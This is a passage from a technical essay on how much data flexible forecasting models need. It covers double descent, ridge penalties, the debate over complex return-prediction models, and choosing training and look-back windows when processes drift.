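| Loss, 4,600 rows ($R^2$) | 0.576 | 0.550 | – |

On these tasks, the most flexible model had its largest lead when data was scarce, which is the opposite of the old ranking. The row counts include data held back for validation and testing, so 130 rows left only about 83 for training. TabPFN-3 could do well with so few because it had already learned what relationships in tables generally look like and only had to identify which of them fitted the data.

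The old ranking therefore still holds, at least roughly, for models that start from random weights and learn only from the target data, but not for models that have already learned from other data. The number of weights in TabPFN-3 is a poor guide to how many rows it needs, because none of those weights has to be estimated from the new table.

The size of TabPFN-3's lead is less certain than the fact that it led. CatBoost ran with default settings in this experiment, though TabPFN-3 also beat a tuned CatBoost on the full datasets, with an AUC of 0.764 against 0.750 and an $R^2$ of 0.537 against 0.487. Linear regression is a weak competitor at 130 rows. One of the four loss datasets has 52 predictors, and using ordinary least squares to fit 52 coefficients to about 83 examples gives a very large estimation error. Ridge regression would have been a fairer test of simple methods. The small samples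 were also random subsets of large datasets, and a lender with only 130 loans may have a less varied or less typical collection.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks borrowers, so a model can score well even if all its probabilities are too low. Baesens and colleagues found that TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets in their main comparison, by an average of 1.42 percentage points. Logistic regression was off by an average of only 0.08 points. A lender can correct this bias with a separate adjustment, but estimating the adjustment also takes data. A similar bias would matter to the shop, because to order stock it needs to forecast how much it will sell as well as which months will be better.

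## Whether very large models can generalise from short, noisy histories

TabPFN-3 can have far more weights than a table has rows because it learned those weights from other tables. But some models that learn only from the data at hand also have many more coefficients than examples, and they still predict well despite fitting every example exactly, noise included. Machine learning researchers have documented such cases repeatedly since about 2019. If the same holds for noisy series, arguments that count coefficients, such as the crossover formula, may greatly overstate how much history a flexible model needs.

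### Double descent

As a model grows, its error on new data can fall, rise to a peak, and then fall again. This pattern, called double descent, appears even in linear regression, where we can calculate it exactly.

Suppose a regression has $T$ examples and $P$ independent, normally distributed features with variance 1. A feature is any input, such as a past value or a transformation of it like its square. The signal has variance $S$, spread evenly over the features, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$.

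When $P$ is smaller than $T-1$, least squares has one solution, and estimation adds $\sigma^2 P/(T-P-1)$ to the expected squared error. This term is close to the earlier $\sigma^2 p/T$ when $P$ is small but grows rapidly as $P$ approaches $T$.

When $P$ equals $T$, exactly one set of coefficients fits all the training data. Some combinations of features will have hardly varied in that data, so fitting the noise along them takes very large coefficients. New inputs vary more along those combinations, so the large coefficients produce large forecast errors.

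When $P$ is larger than $T$, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, also arrives at this solution in a linear model if it starts from zero. For $P > T+1$, its expected squared error exceeds the noise variance by

$$\underbrace{S\left(1-\frac{T}{P}\right)}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2\,\frac{T}{P-T-1}}_{\text{variance}}.$$

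The bias arises because $T$ examples give information about the rule in only $T$ of the $P$ directions, and the solution sets the slope to zero in the rest. The variance falls because, with more features, smaller coefficients can fit the same noise. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the large-sample version of this formula in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, but they print the fraction in the bias term upside down.

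For 100 examples, the table shows the added error divided by the signal variance, so forecasting the mean gives a value of 1. The ridge columns use the best possible penalty and a large-sample formula.

| Features | No penalty, $R^2=0.8$ | Best ridge, $R^2=0.8$ | No penalty, $R^2=0.05$ | Best ridge, $R^2=0.05$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 2.1 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 19 | 0.91 |
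| 90 | 2.5 | 0.35 | 190 | 0.95 |
| 110 | 2.9 | 0.43 | 211 | 0.96 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 20 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.2 | 1.00 |

Noise raises the peak in direct proportion to its variance and limits what the second descent can achieve. With more features than examples, the minimum-norm solution beats the mean only if $S/\sigma^2$ is greater than $P/(P-T-1)$. This threshold is always above 1, so the solution never beats the mean when the signal share is below one half, however many features there are. In the noisy column, the error falls from 211 to 1.2 only because the forecasts shrink towards the mean.

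Near the peak, a longer history can make forecasts worse. With 110 features and $R^2 = 0.8$, increasing the history from 50 to 100 examples raises the added error from 0.76 to 2.9.

The table assumes that every model contains the whole rule. If the rule involves thousands of features, a small model misses most of it, and adding features captures more signal. Error in the second descent can then fall below the lowest error of any small model. This is the main reason to expect very large models to help, although the condition on the signal share still applies to the unpenalised fit.

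### The best ridge penalty

Least squares finds the slope in each direction by dividing by $d^2$, the variance of the training inputs in that direction. Ridge regression divides by $d^2+\lambda$, so a direction in which the inputs hardly varied no longer produces an enormous slope. This removes the peak from the ridge columns.

If nothing is known about which features matter, the best penalty for the regression above is

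$$\lambda^* = \frac{P}{T}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{S} = \frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{P(1-R^2)}{R^2}.$$

The second fraction is the crossover length $T^*$ against the mean, so the best penalty is $T^*/T$. Doubling the noise variance doubles this penalty, and doubling the history halves it. With 100 features and 100 examples, the best penalty is 0.25 at a signal share of 0.8 and 19 at a share of 0.05. If there is no signal, the best penalty is infinite and the forecast is just the mean. Guo and colleagues prove this last result for large samples.

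With the best penalty, ridge regression never does worse than the mean on average, so strictly there is no crossover length. This is the strongest argument for large models, but the gain may be too small to matter. With 200 features and a signal share of 0.05, ridge regression removes 2% of the signal variance, or about 0.1% of the total squared error. The forecaster must also choose the penalty without knowing the signal share.

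The formula depends on the features having equal variances. When a few strong features carry the signal alongside thousands of weak ones, the best penalty can be zero or even negative, because the weak features already act as a penalty.

### Effective degrees of freedom

The degrees of freedom defined earlier measure how closely fitted values follow the noise in their own targets. For ridge regression with an unpenalised intercept, they are

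$$\text{df}(\lambda) = 1 + \sum_j \frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2+\lambda},$$

where $d_j^2$ is the variance of the training inputs in direction $j$. Each direction counts as almost one if it varies much more than $\lambda$ and as almost zero if it varies much less. A regression with 1,000 features and a huge penalty therefore has barely more than one degree of freedom. With no penalty, the total is $P+1$ if there are fewer than $T-1$ features, but it cannot exceed $T$. A model with 12,000 features and 12 examples has at most 12 degrees of freedom.

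The objection that parameter count does not measure flexibility is therefore correct, as it was for the 78-weight MLP. Degrees of freedom measure how much noise a model has fitted, but they do not determine its forecast error. Every model that fits its training data exactly has $T$ degrees of freedom, yet the errors of such models in the noisy column above range from 211 to 1.2. How much the fitted noise increases the error depends on how much of it carries over into forecasts from new inputs.

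### When an exact fit is harmless

Benign overfitting means fitting the noise exactly with little harm to forecasts. Suppose $k$ strong features with variance 1 carry the whole signal, and $M$ weak features with a small variance $\tau^2$ carry none. If $M$ is much larger than $T$, the regression can fit the noise using tiny coefficients on the weak features. In a new example, the weak features take unrelated values, so their contributions largely cancel. The variance of the forecast is roughly

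$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{T}+\frac{T}{M}\right).$$

With 5 strong features, 10,000 weak ones and 100 examples, this is 6% of the noise variance. The weak features also shrink the strong coefficients, as a ridge penalty of $M\tau^2/T$ would. If the weak features have a variance of $\tau^2 = 0.001$, the penalty is 0.1 and has little effect. If their variance were 1, the penalty would be 100 and would remove almost all of the signal.

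In 2020, Peter Bartlett and three coauthors proved a general version of this result. It requires few strong directions relative to the number of examples, very many weak directions of similar size, and a signal that lies in the strong directions. Exact fitting does harm when the number of features is close to the number of examples, and usually when there are only a few inputs. The nearest-neighbours method with $k=1$ fits its training data exactly, and its forecast error stays near $2\sigma^2$ however long the history is.

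The shop's network has only five inputs. Adding hidden units would create more features, but they would all be smooth functions of the same five sales figures and strongly correlated. These features would not provide thousands of weak directions of similar size, so there is no good reason to expect benign overfitting.

Researchers have also observed double descent in neural networks, but *Virtue of Complexity* (양, 2025), a set of Korean lecture slides, describes the theory for networks as still insufficient. These findings do not contradict Baum and Haussler's lower bound, which concerns the hardest distributions. 양 also cautions that adding irrelevant features does not help, and that more and cleaner data still improve machine learning forecasts.

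### Twelve months of stock returns

Monthly stock returns are a hard test because they are very noisy. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argue that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, and that models with more parameters than observations do better.

*The Virtue of Complexity* (2022), a set of slides, describes a test that forecasts next month's return on a broad index of US shares, using data from 1926 to 2020. The inputs are 15 predictors, such as interest rates, inflation, dividend yields and the latest return. A program passes random weighted sums of these predictors through a sine function to produce up to 12,000 "random Fourier features". It then fits a ridge regression to the latest 12 months, forecasts the next month, and repeats this every month. The result is a neural network with one hidden layer whose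 first-layer weights stay at their random starting values.

The forecast sets how much to invest in the market, so the strategy's return is the forecast multiplied by the market's return. Kelly and colleagues measure performance mainly by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation. As the number of features rose, the strategy's volatility peaked near 12 features and then fell, while its average return kept rising. The largest models had an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4. Their alpha, the average return that exposure to the market does not explain, had a t-statistic of 2.9. The strategy almost never bet on the market falling, and it had moved out of the market before 14 of 15 recessions.

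According to the slides, the Sharpe ratio also nearly doubles relative to buying and holding shares. That is hard to reconcile with the market Sharpe ratio of 0.51 that Guo and colleagues report for 1931 to 2020, though they scaled returns by recent volatility. A strategy can have a positive alpha without a higher Sharpe ratio than the market's, because it can add value when combined with an investment in the market.

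The mathematical part of the claim is better supported than the interpretation of this experiment. Kelly and colleagues proved that, with suitable shrinkage, the Sharpe ratio rises with the number of features when smaller models omit part of the true rule. (As the Korean slides note, it falls when the model already contains the whole rule.) But the theorem describes the limit as the numbers of features and observations both grow without bound, and 12 months of data is far from that limit.

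The theory also gives reason to doubt the size of the gains. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, points out that in Kelly and colleagues' own calibration, a model with ten features per observation has a Sharpe ratio of 0.05, a seventh of the ratio that perfect knowledge of the rule would give. If the 0.05 is monthly, it is about 0.17 a year, less than half the reported 0.4.

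### Profit and forecast accuracy

The Sharpe ratio and squared error measure different things. Doubling every forecast doubles the strategy's average return and volatility, so the Sharpe ratio stays the same, but the squared error may become much worse.

In the regression used for the double-descent table, the product of the minimum-norm forecast and the outcome has a positive expected value, $S\,T/P$. With 1,000 features and a signal share of 0.05, the added squared error is three times that of the mean, but an investor who followed the forecasts would still make money on average. Kelly and colleagues' theorem can therefore be correct even if large models forecast returns less accurately than a constant. Accuracy matters more for the shop, because it has to order a specific number of units.

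### Nagel's momentum explanation

Nagel argues that the 12,000-feature model does not learn a forecasting rule from its 12 months of data. In any regression without a penalty and with more features than examples, the forecast is a weighted sum of past returns, and the weights depend on how closely the current predictors resemble those of each earlier month. With thousands of random features, this similarity is approximately

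$$\exp\left(-2\,\lVert \mathbf{x}_t-\mathbf{x}_{t-k}\rVert^2\right),$$

where $\mathbf{x}_t$ contains the 15 predictors in month $t$. Most of the predictors change slowly, so the most recent months are usually the most similar and their returns get the largest weights. This is a momentum strategy, which invests more after the market has risen. When the predictors are volatile, even recent months look different, all the weights shrink, and the strategy invests less.

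To test this explanation, Nagel wrote down a rule with both properties:

$$\text{position}_t = \frac{1}{20\,v_t}\cdot\frac{12\,r_t + 11\,r_{t-1} + \dots + 1\,r_{t-11}}{78}.$$

Here $r_t$ is the return in month $t$, and $v_t$ is the average variance of the 15 predictors over the last 12 months. The most recent return gets twelve times the weight of the oldest. Nothing in the rule is fitted to returns in the training window.

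Nagel compared the two strategies on the actual data and on two altered versions. One altered version added a component to returns that made rises tend to reverse. The other randomly flipped the signs of the monthly shocks to each predictor, which destroyed much of the predictors' information but kept their persistence and swings in volatility. The table gives information ratios, which divide alpha by the volatility of the part of the return that the market does not explain.

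| Data | 12,000 random features | Simple momentum rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actual | 0.255 | 0.388 |
| Returns that reverse | −0.193 | −0.432 |
| Predictors with flipped shocks | 0.228 | 0.388 |

On the actual data, the simple rule had the higher ratio. Controlling for the simple rule's returns cut the large model's alpha by about two-thirds and lowered the t-statistic from 2.4 to 0.9. When returns reversed, the large model kept buying after rises and lost money. When Nagel scrambled the predictors, the large model did almost as well as before. Almost all the gains came before the 1970s.

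Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the recent challenges have little bearing on their theory or findings. According to the Korean slides, they regard Nagel's rule as a simple summary of what the complex model does. They also say that a model naturally fails if someone changes the returns but not the predictors. When they replaced the predictors with artificial ones that were equally persistent but unrelated to returns, the model lost its forecasting ability.

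That last test provides only limited evidence against Nagel because its artificial predictors had constant volatility, so they could not reproduce the volatility timing that Nagel considers essential. The sign-flipping test preserves that timing, which makes it the better test of Nagel's explanation. It does not show whether predictor volatility itself helps predict future returns. Even if it does, a model did not learn that relationship from the 12 returns if it would have used volatility in the same way whatever those returns were.

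The reversal test is less conclusive. The added component had a standard deviation of 10% a month, roughly twice the market's, which made the series harder to learn from. The loss also had a t-statistic of only −1.8. But noise alone should have pushed the alpha towards zero, not made it negative.

If Nagel is right, the large model at $T=12$ behaves like a method that needs little data, despite its 12,000 coefficients. Its similarity formula fixes the shape of the rule in advance, and that shape happened to suit the historical data.

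### Intercepts and averages

Kelly and colleagues fitted their regressions without an intercept, the constant that lets a model forecast the average return. Buncic argued in 2025 that simple models achieve higher Sharpe ratios once the regression has an intercept and the results are combined differently. According to the Korean slides, Kelly and Malamud reply that omitting the intercept stops the model from simply following momentum, and that the simple models have much lower information ratios.

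Guo and colleagues show that omitting the intercept does not achieve this, because random features have nonzero averages and their coefficients can together reproduce the average return. When Guo and colleagues centred the features and included an intercept, the model added little to a plain 12-month average of past returns. The table covers 1931 to 2020.

| Forecast | Sharpe ratio | $R^2$ relative to 12-month average | t-statistic of alpha | Same, controlling for 12-month average |
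|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12-month average | 0.43 | 0 | 2.70 | – |
| Random features, no penalty | 0.45 | −0.01 | 3.18 | 1.46 |
| Random features, $z=1{,}000$ | 0.45 | 0.00 | 2.91 | 1.16 |
| Random features, penalty chosen each month | 0.43 | −0.01 | 2.82 | 0.69 |

Here $z$ is the ridge penalty, and Kelly and colleagues got their highest Sharpe ratio at $z = 1{,}000$. Guo and colleagues also replaced the predictors with values from a randomly chosen period. In about two-thirds of these trials, the irrelevant predictors gave a higher Sharpe ratio than the real ones.

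The results are good evidence that the 12-month model found little in the predictors, but they don't show that the predictors contain no signal. At a signal share of 0.01, estimating even one coefficient well enough to beat the mean takes about 99 months of data, so the 12-month model would probably fail even if a weak signal existed. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) addresses this problem by deriving a lower bound on true predictability, which it applies to ridge regressions with up to 20,000 random features.

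The benchmark is also weak when judged by squared error. If returns are independent, a 12-month average adds a twelfth of the noise variance, or 8%, to the squared error, while a 50-year average adds only 0.2%. Matching the 12-month average is therefore a poor result for a forecaster, even though the average was profitable as a trading rule before 1975.

The automatic choice of penalty is weaker evidence than Guo and colleagues suggest. Their program selected the largest available penalty in 48% of months, which they take as support for the view that the predictors have no forecasting power. But it chose each month's penalty by fitting 11 months and testing on one. When the test is a single very noisy return, the average will forecast better about half the time, even if the predictors contain a weak signal. Guo and colleagues show that this kind of tuning matches the best penalty in large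 samples, but here each test used only one month.

Researchers disagree about how to combine results from different sets of random weights. Kelly and colleagues repeated the experiment with many sets, calculated the performance of each run, and averaged the results. Nagel cites Berk's objection that an investor could not have earned this average Sharpe ratio. When Buncic instead averaged the forecasts before measuring performance, the advantage of larger models disappeared.

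Kelly and Malamud reply that an average of many small models is itself a large model. This is mathematically correct, since averaging 1,000 regressions with ten features each gives one linear model with 10,000 features. But by averaging small models, a forecaster can get the benefit without fitting any model that has more coefficients than observations. The method of averaging hardly affects the largest models, so it does not settle whether their forecasts contain anything beyond momentum.

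### Noise in the predictors

In *The Limited Virtue of Complexity in a Noisy World* (2025), Cartea, Jin and Shi raised a different objection, about errors in the predictors rather than noise in returns. According to a summary by the Oxford-Man Institute, they accept that complexity can help with proper regularisation, but find that the Sharpe ratio and $R^2$ both fall steadily as the predictors become noisier. When a model includes only some of the relevant predictors, increasing complexity beyond an optimal level can make performance worse.

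CXO Advisory's *Factor Model Complexity Versus Predictive Power* (2025) describes three tests. One used simulated predictors without noise. Another applied a neural network with varying numbers of inputs to US stocks from 1991 to 2023. The third used simulated predictors whose noise either stayed fixed or increased with complexity.

According to the Korean slides, Kelly and Malamud reply that this theory is a special case of their own and that any model will fail given enough noise. They also say that the results with artificially added noise conflict with those from real data. The reply is partly fair, because the damage depends on how noisy the real predictors are, and adding noise to them does not measure that.

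A more specific concern about random features is that all 12,000 are functions of the same 15 numbers. An error in the inflation figure affects every feature, and generating more features cannot remove it. If the 12,000 predictors instead had independent measurement errors, a model could average much of the error away.

### Other markets and longer windows

Kelly and colleagues report the same rise in Sharpe ratios with complexity for international shares, bonds, commodities, currencies and interest rates, so a fluke in US share prices is a less likely explanation. But economists have found momentum in most of these markets too, so the wider evidence does not show whether the rise comes from learning or from the mechanism that Nagel describes.

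*Virtue or Mirage?* (Kılıç, 2026) applied ridge regression with random features to eight exchange rates against the dollar. With short training windows, the method forecast much better than ordinary least squares, as expected from a penalty that removes the peak in error. Persistence, the best forecast for a random walk, is the more important benchmark. Kılıç treats complexity as having failed in this setting and asks how strong the signal would have to be for it to succeed.

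*Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) finds that even where complexity helps, adding features stops improving results at ten features per observation in theory and at 50 in the stock return data. For a 12-month window, 50 per observation is 600 features rather than 12,000.

The evidence is more favourable for models trained on many stocks at once. *Complexity for the Pricing Kernel* (2025) used 360 months of data and up to 360,000 factors, which are portfolios built from the characteristics of individual companies. Its largest model reduced pricing errors by 54.8% compared with a well-known six-factor model. Each month provides returns for many stocks, so the model has far more than 360 observations.

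Nagel finds an earlier study of this kind more convincing than the market-timing result because the earlier Sharpe ratio was substantially higher with 360 months of training data than with 12. A model that learns from its data should do better with more of it. In the market-timing experiment, the 12-month window did better than longer ones.

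## How much old data to use when the process changes

A forecaster can train on only the most recent part of the history, known as the training window. Momentum may explain why the 12-month window beat longer ones in the stock market experiment. More generally, short windows can win when the rule that links past values to future ones changes, because old data then describe a rule that no longer holds. The crossover formulas are based on a fixed rule.

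### A coefficient that drifts

Suppose that $y_t = \beta_t x_t + \varepsilon_t$, where the input $x_t$ has variance 1, the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and the coefficient $\beta_t$ changes by $\delta$ every month. For the shop, $x_t$ could be the size of a monthly discount, whose effect weakens as customers get used to it. Least squares on the last $h$ months estimates roughly the average coefficient over those months. Their average age is $(h+1)/2$ months, so the estimate lags behind the current coefficient by $\delta(h+1)/2$. The expected squared forecast error exceeds the noise variance by about

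$$\underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{h}}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{\delta^2 (h+1)^2}{4}}_{\text{squared bias}}, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad h^* \approx \left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

| Noise variance | Drift per month | Best window (months) | Added error, best window | Added error, 120 months |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.01 | 27 | 0.057 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 54 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
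| 1 | 0.08 | 6 | 0.25 | 23 |

Multiplying the noise variance by eight doubles the best window, and multiplying the drift by eight cuts it to about a quarter. The window need not be exactly the best one. In the first row, any window from 17 to 40 months keeps the added error no more than 20% above its minimum, so the shop could use all 36 months of its data.

Song and Ding (2026) proved in *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity* that the same cube-root rule holds for ridge regression when the penalty's bias and the drift do not interact. In their simulations, the best window fell from 128 to 32 observations when the drift became eight times as fast, exactly as the rule predicts. They also found that drift in a coefficient does little harm if its input hardly varies. Lengthening the window from 16 to 256 observations lowered the $R^2$ from 0.57 to −2.37 when that input had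 a variance of 1, but raised it from 0.60 to 0.67 when the variance was 0.004.

Drift also means that a model can fall behind again after passing its crossover length. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and a model has ten coefficients, one of which drifts by 0.01 a month. The variance term is then about $\sigma^2 p/(h-p-1)$. If the model can capture a signal with variance 0.5, it beats a forecast of the mean with a window of roughly 33 to 127 months, but not with a longer one. Without drift, it would stay ahead. If the signal variance is only 0.25, no window is good enough, because the added error is at least 0.29.

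Song and Ding compared a linear ridge regression on eight inputs with a quadratic one on 44 features, in a simulation with gradual drift and a strong interaction between two inputs. When the signal had twice the variance of the noise, the quadratic model did better at every window from 16 to 256 observations. When the signal had a quarter of the noise variance, the quadratic model did worse with 64 observations or fewer and better with 128 or more. More noise therefore increased the number of observations the quadratic model needed to outperform the linear one, even though the rule was drifting.

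### Sudden breaks

In 2007, Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann studied how much data to use after a sudden break. They showed that the best window balances the bias from including data before the break against the variance from using only data after it, according to *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The best window can therefore include some data the forecaster knows is outdated.

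Suppose the shop raised its prices six months ago and average monthly sales fell by 50 units, while random variation has a standard deviation of 100. If the shop estimates the new average from the six months since then, its typical error is 41 units. Adding the three months before the price rise lowers the error to 37, and using all 36 months raises it to 45. If sales had fallen by 200 units, using all 36 months would give an error of nearly 170, and the shop should discard all data from before the price rise.

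Forecasters rarely know the size of a break and often don't know its date. Later researchers combined forecasts from several windows to avoid choosing one. Exponential smoothing needs no cut-off because it gives observations less weight as they age. Capponi and colleagues point out that earlier work on choosing a window usually assumed a linear model and a particular kind of change, such as a single break or a random walk.

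### Choosing a model and a window together

Capponi and colleagues derived an error bound that does not depend on the form of the model or the pattern of change. Let $\mathcal{E}(f)$ be the squared error of a rule $f$ above the best achievable now. If a program picks the rule $\hat f$ that best fits the last $k$ periods from a class $\mathcal{F}$ (such as all linear rules), then with probability at least $1-a$,

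$$\mathcal{E}(\hat f) \lesssim \underbrace{\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\mathcal{E}(f)}_{\text{wrong form}} + \underbrace{M^2\left(r_k(\mathcal{F})+\frac{\log(1/a)}{n_k}\right)}_{\text{too little data}} + \underbrace{M^2\max_{\tau}\text{TV}(P_\tau,P_t)}_{\text{outdated data}}.$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples, and $M$ is a limit on the size of outcomes and forecasts. The complexity term $r_k(\mathcal{F})$ measures how well the rules in $\mathcal{F}$ can fit random noise. For a linear model with $d$ inputs, it is at most proportional to $d/n_k$. The last term compares the data distribution in each past period, $P_\tau$, with the current one, $P_t$. TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The symbol $\lesssim$ means the inequality holds up to a constant factor.

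A more flexible class lowers the first term but raises the second, and a longer window lowers the second but can raise the third. Capponi and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no method can avoid an error of the same order as the third term, though many real changes are milder. Because the third term takes the maximum, one unusual month raises it as much as a whole window of them. Under steady drift, the third term grows in proportion to $k\delta$, while the penalty in the exact calculation above is about $k^2\delta^2/4$, which is much smaller when the total drift is small. The proof assumes data from different periods are independent.

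In one example from Capponi and colleagues, the true rule is a line whose slope drifts by $\delta$ per period, plus a fixed sine wave of height $\gamma$. A linear model misses the wave, but a flexible kernel model can learn it. The bound gives a best window proportional to $\delta^{-1/2}$ for the linear model and $\delta^{-3/5}$ for the flexible one, so the flexible model should use more history when drift is slow. The flexible model's bound is lower when $\delta$ is less than about $\gamma^5$. Ignoring constants, a wave of height 0.5 is worth learning when the slope drifts by less than 0.03 per period, and a wave of height 0.2 when it drifts by less than 0.0003. Even slow drift can cancel the benefit of a flexible model when the extra pattern is weak. Capponi and colleagues see the slow-drift case as consistent with the "virtue of complexity" and the fast-drift case as its limit.

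The bound can't be used to calculate a window, because nobody knows how far the current distribution has moved. Capponi and colleagues therefore designed a selection method called ATOMS (Adaptive Tournament Model Selection), which works as follows:

1. Set aside a fifth of the trading days in each month as validation data.
2. Train linear models and random forests with various settings on the other days, using windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 months and the full history.
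3. Compare two models by averaging the difference between their squared errors over recent validation months. If a longer average differs from a shorter one by more than noise can explain, treat this as a sign that their relative performance has changed. Choose the length that best balances this risk against the uncertainty of a short average.
4. Draw one model at random and compare it with all the others. Keep those that beat it and repeat, until the model drawn beats every remaining rival.

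Comparing two models' errors on the same days cancels much of their shared noise. With high probability, the selected model's error is close to the best candidate's, apart from constant and logarithmic factors and additional error from limited or outdated validation data.

### Returns on US industries

Capponi and colleagues tested ATOMS on daily returns of 17 US industry portfolios, with 129 predictors and a test period from January 1990 to November 2016. The table gives the average $R^2$ relative to a forecast of zero, calculated from monthly returns.

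| Validation data used to choose the model | Full period | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | Financial crisis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ATOMS (length varies) | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Last 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Last 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| All months | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |

ATOMS raised the $R^2$ by 14% over the best fixed length of history, from 0.043 to 0.049, which cuts squared error by 0.6%. The average monthly Sharpe ratio of a portfolio based on the forecasts rose from 0.30 to 0.33.

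All four methods in the table chose from the same candidates, which included every training window. The 14% gain therefore measures the benefit of varying the amount of validation data, not of choosing the training window and the model together. Testing the joint choice would require a benchmark with a fixed training window.

The 1990 result, which Capponi and colleagues call their starkest, is based on five months. The data began in September 1987, so only 33 to 37 months were available, and the 32-month window left out at most five months that the longer windows included. From July 1990, the omitted months included October 1987, when the stock market crashed. The contrast between 0.009 and −0.031 may therefore reflect one extreme month more than a general advantage of recent data. In the financial crisis, using all months worked best among the fixed lengths. Capponi and colleagues suggest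 that a longer window can make comparisons more stable because crisis data are so volatile. This fits the rule that the best window is longer when data are noisier.

The inputs may also be flawed, because the researchers assigned monthly economic series to every trading day of the month. Unless they lagged those series, forecasts early in a month used information from later in it. This would make returns look more predictable for every method, so it casts more doubt on the size of the $R^2$ values than on their order.

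The same study also made a simpler comparison, changing the model and the training window at once. In each of the three recessions, a ridge regression trained on 64 months beat a random forest trained on the full history in more than half of the industries. Song and Ding used the same portfolios and predictors but varied the window separately for each model. The table gives their average $R^2$ values, which are not comparable with those above because they are for daily returns.

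| Training window | Random forest | Ridge regression, tuned penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| 16 months | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| 64 months | 0.337 | 0.367 |
| All history | 0.295 | 0.360 |

The more flexible model did best with the shortest window, contrary to the usual advice. Sixteen months of daily data gives more than 300 examples, which may have been enough for the forest because averaging many trees limits its variance. In Song and Ding's theory, the ranking depends on both each model's variance and how much drift reduces its accuracy. A flexible model does not always need the longest history, even if it needs more data than a simple one when the process is stable.

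### Longer histories for neural networks

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, also found that training transformers on less data from standard forecasting datasets often did not hurt their forecasts. The older data may have been outdated, or the transformers of that time may have made little use of the extra examples.

Later results are more favourable to long histories. Dai and colleagues trained the linear model DLinear and the newer transformer PatchTST on increasingly long histories from their 23 forecasting tasks. Lengthening the history from 1,024 to 8,192 values lowered the average MASE from 1.04 to 0.93 for DLinear and from 0.89 to 0.83 for PatchTST. Both models improved with each increase in length, at every horizon tested. These are averages over all the tasks, so longer histories may still have increased the error on some.

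### Learning the rule and reading the current state

This applies to the history used for training. The look-back window can be much shorter. For an AR(1) process, the window needs only one value, but estimating the coefficient takes many more. If the true coefficient is 0.9, an estimate from 36 months of data has a standard error of about 0.07, and halving that error takes 144 months.

A global model, trained on many series, may also need a long look-back window, because it has to infer which rule each series follows. Suppose half the series follow an AR(1) process with $\phi = 0.9$ and the other half one with $\phi = -0.9$. If the latest value is 2, the next should be near 1.8 under the first rule and −1.8 under the second. With only the latest value, the best forecast is always zero, and its mean squared error is more than five times the noise variance. If the previous value was also near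 2, the positive coefficient is much more likely. A local model doesn't have this problem, because it has already estimated the coefficient of its one series in training.

Butera and colleagues call the two tasks process identification and conditional forecasting. They showed that the best possible forecast averages the forecasts of all plausible rules, weighted by how probable each rule is given the window. If each rule depends on the last $P$ values, the expected squared error is

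$$\sigma^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{variance of the forecast across the rules that remain plausible}\big].$$

The second term can reach zero only if the window is longer than $P$, unless the last $P$ values are always enough to determine the forecast.

Butera and colleagues tested local and global networks on 1,000 simulated series, each with its own nonlinear rule based on the last two values. Local networks came close to the minimum error with a window of two values, but a global network needed a much longer one. They then gave the global network the last two values plus 46 older ones from the same series, with a gap between the two groups. It also came close to the minimum error, although the older values had no direct effect on the next one.

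Two pretrained forecasters behaved similarly on real traffic, energy and climate data. On most datasets, adding values from at least two weeks earlier to the latest 24 helped about as much as extending the window without a gap. But a gap of exactly two weeks keeps the older values in step with the weekly cycle, so they may have helped by showing typical levels for the same hours of the week as well as by helping the forecasters identify the process.

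*When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?* (2026) notes that the theorem's memory length $P$ can be short in a regular cycle, because a few values may be enough to locate the current position. Yet a longer window keeps helping until it covers almost the full cycle, because the model has not yet seen the rest of the pattern.

Training can store the rule in a model's weights instead. Dai and colleagues trained separate networks on series that followed opposite rules, then had each network forecast new series from 96 values. When they swapped the learned weights between the networks, the forecasts moved towards the other rule in all 54 conditions. Forecasts from the same 96 values also became more accurate when the training history was longer.

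When the rule behind a series changes, a local model has to be retrained, while a global model can respond as soon as its window contains enough values that follow the new rule. Until then, a long window mixes values from the old rule and the new one.

### The best look-back window

In a linear model, each extra lag costs about $\sigma^2/T$ in estimation error, so with a longer training history, smaller gains justify an extra lag and the best look-back window becomes longer. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting*, extended this argument to neural networks, which they treated as many linear pieces joined together. When noise is the main source of estimation error, their formula implies that

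$$d^* \propto \left(\frac{D}{N\sigma^2}\right)^{1/\alpha},$$

where $d^*$ is the number of independent features in the best window, $D$ is the number of training examples, $N$ is the number of linear pieces, and $\alpha$ measures how quickly the features decline in importance. In this formula, doubling the noise variance shortens the best look-back window as much as halving the training data would. The best training window, by contrast, becomes longer with noise. Observation noise can partly offset the shortening, because it makes older values more useful as inputs.

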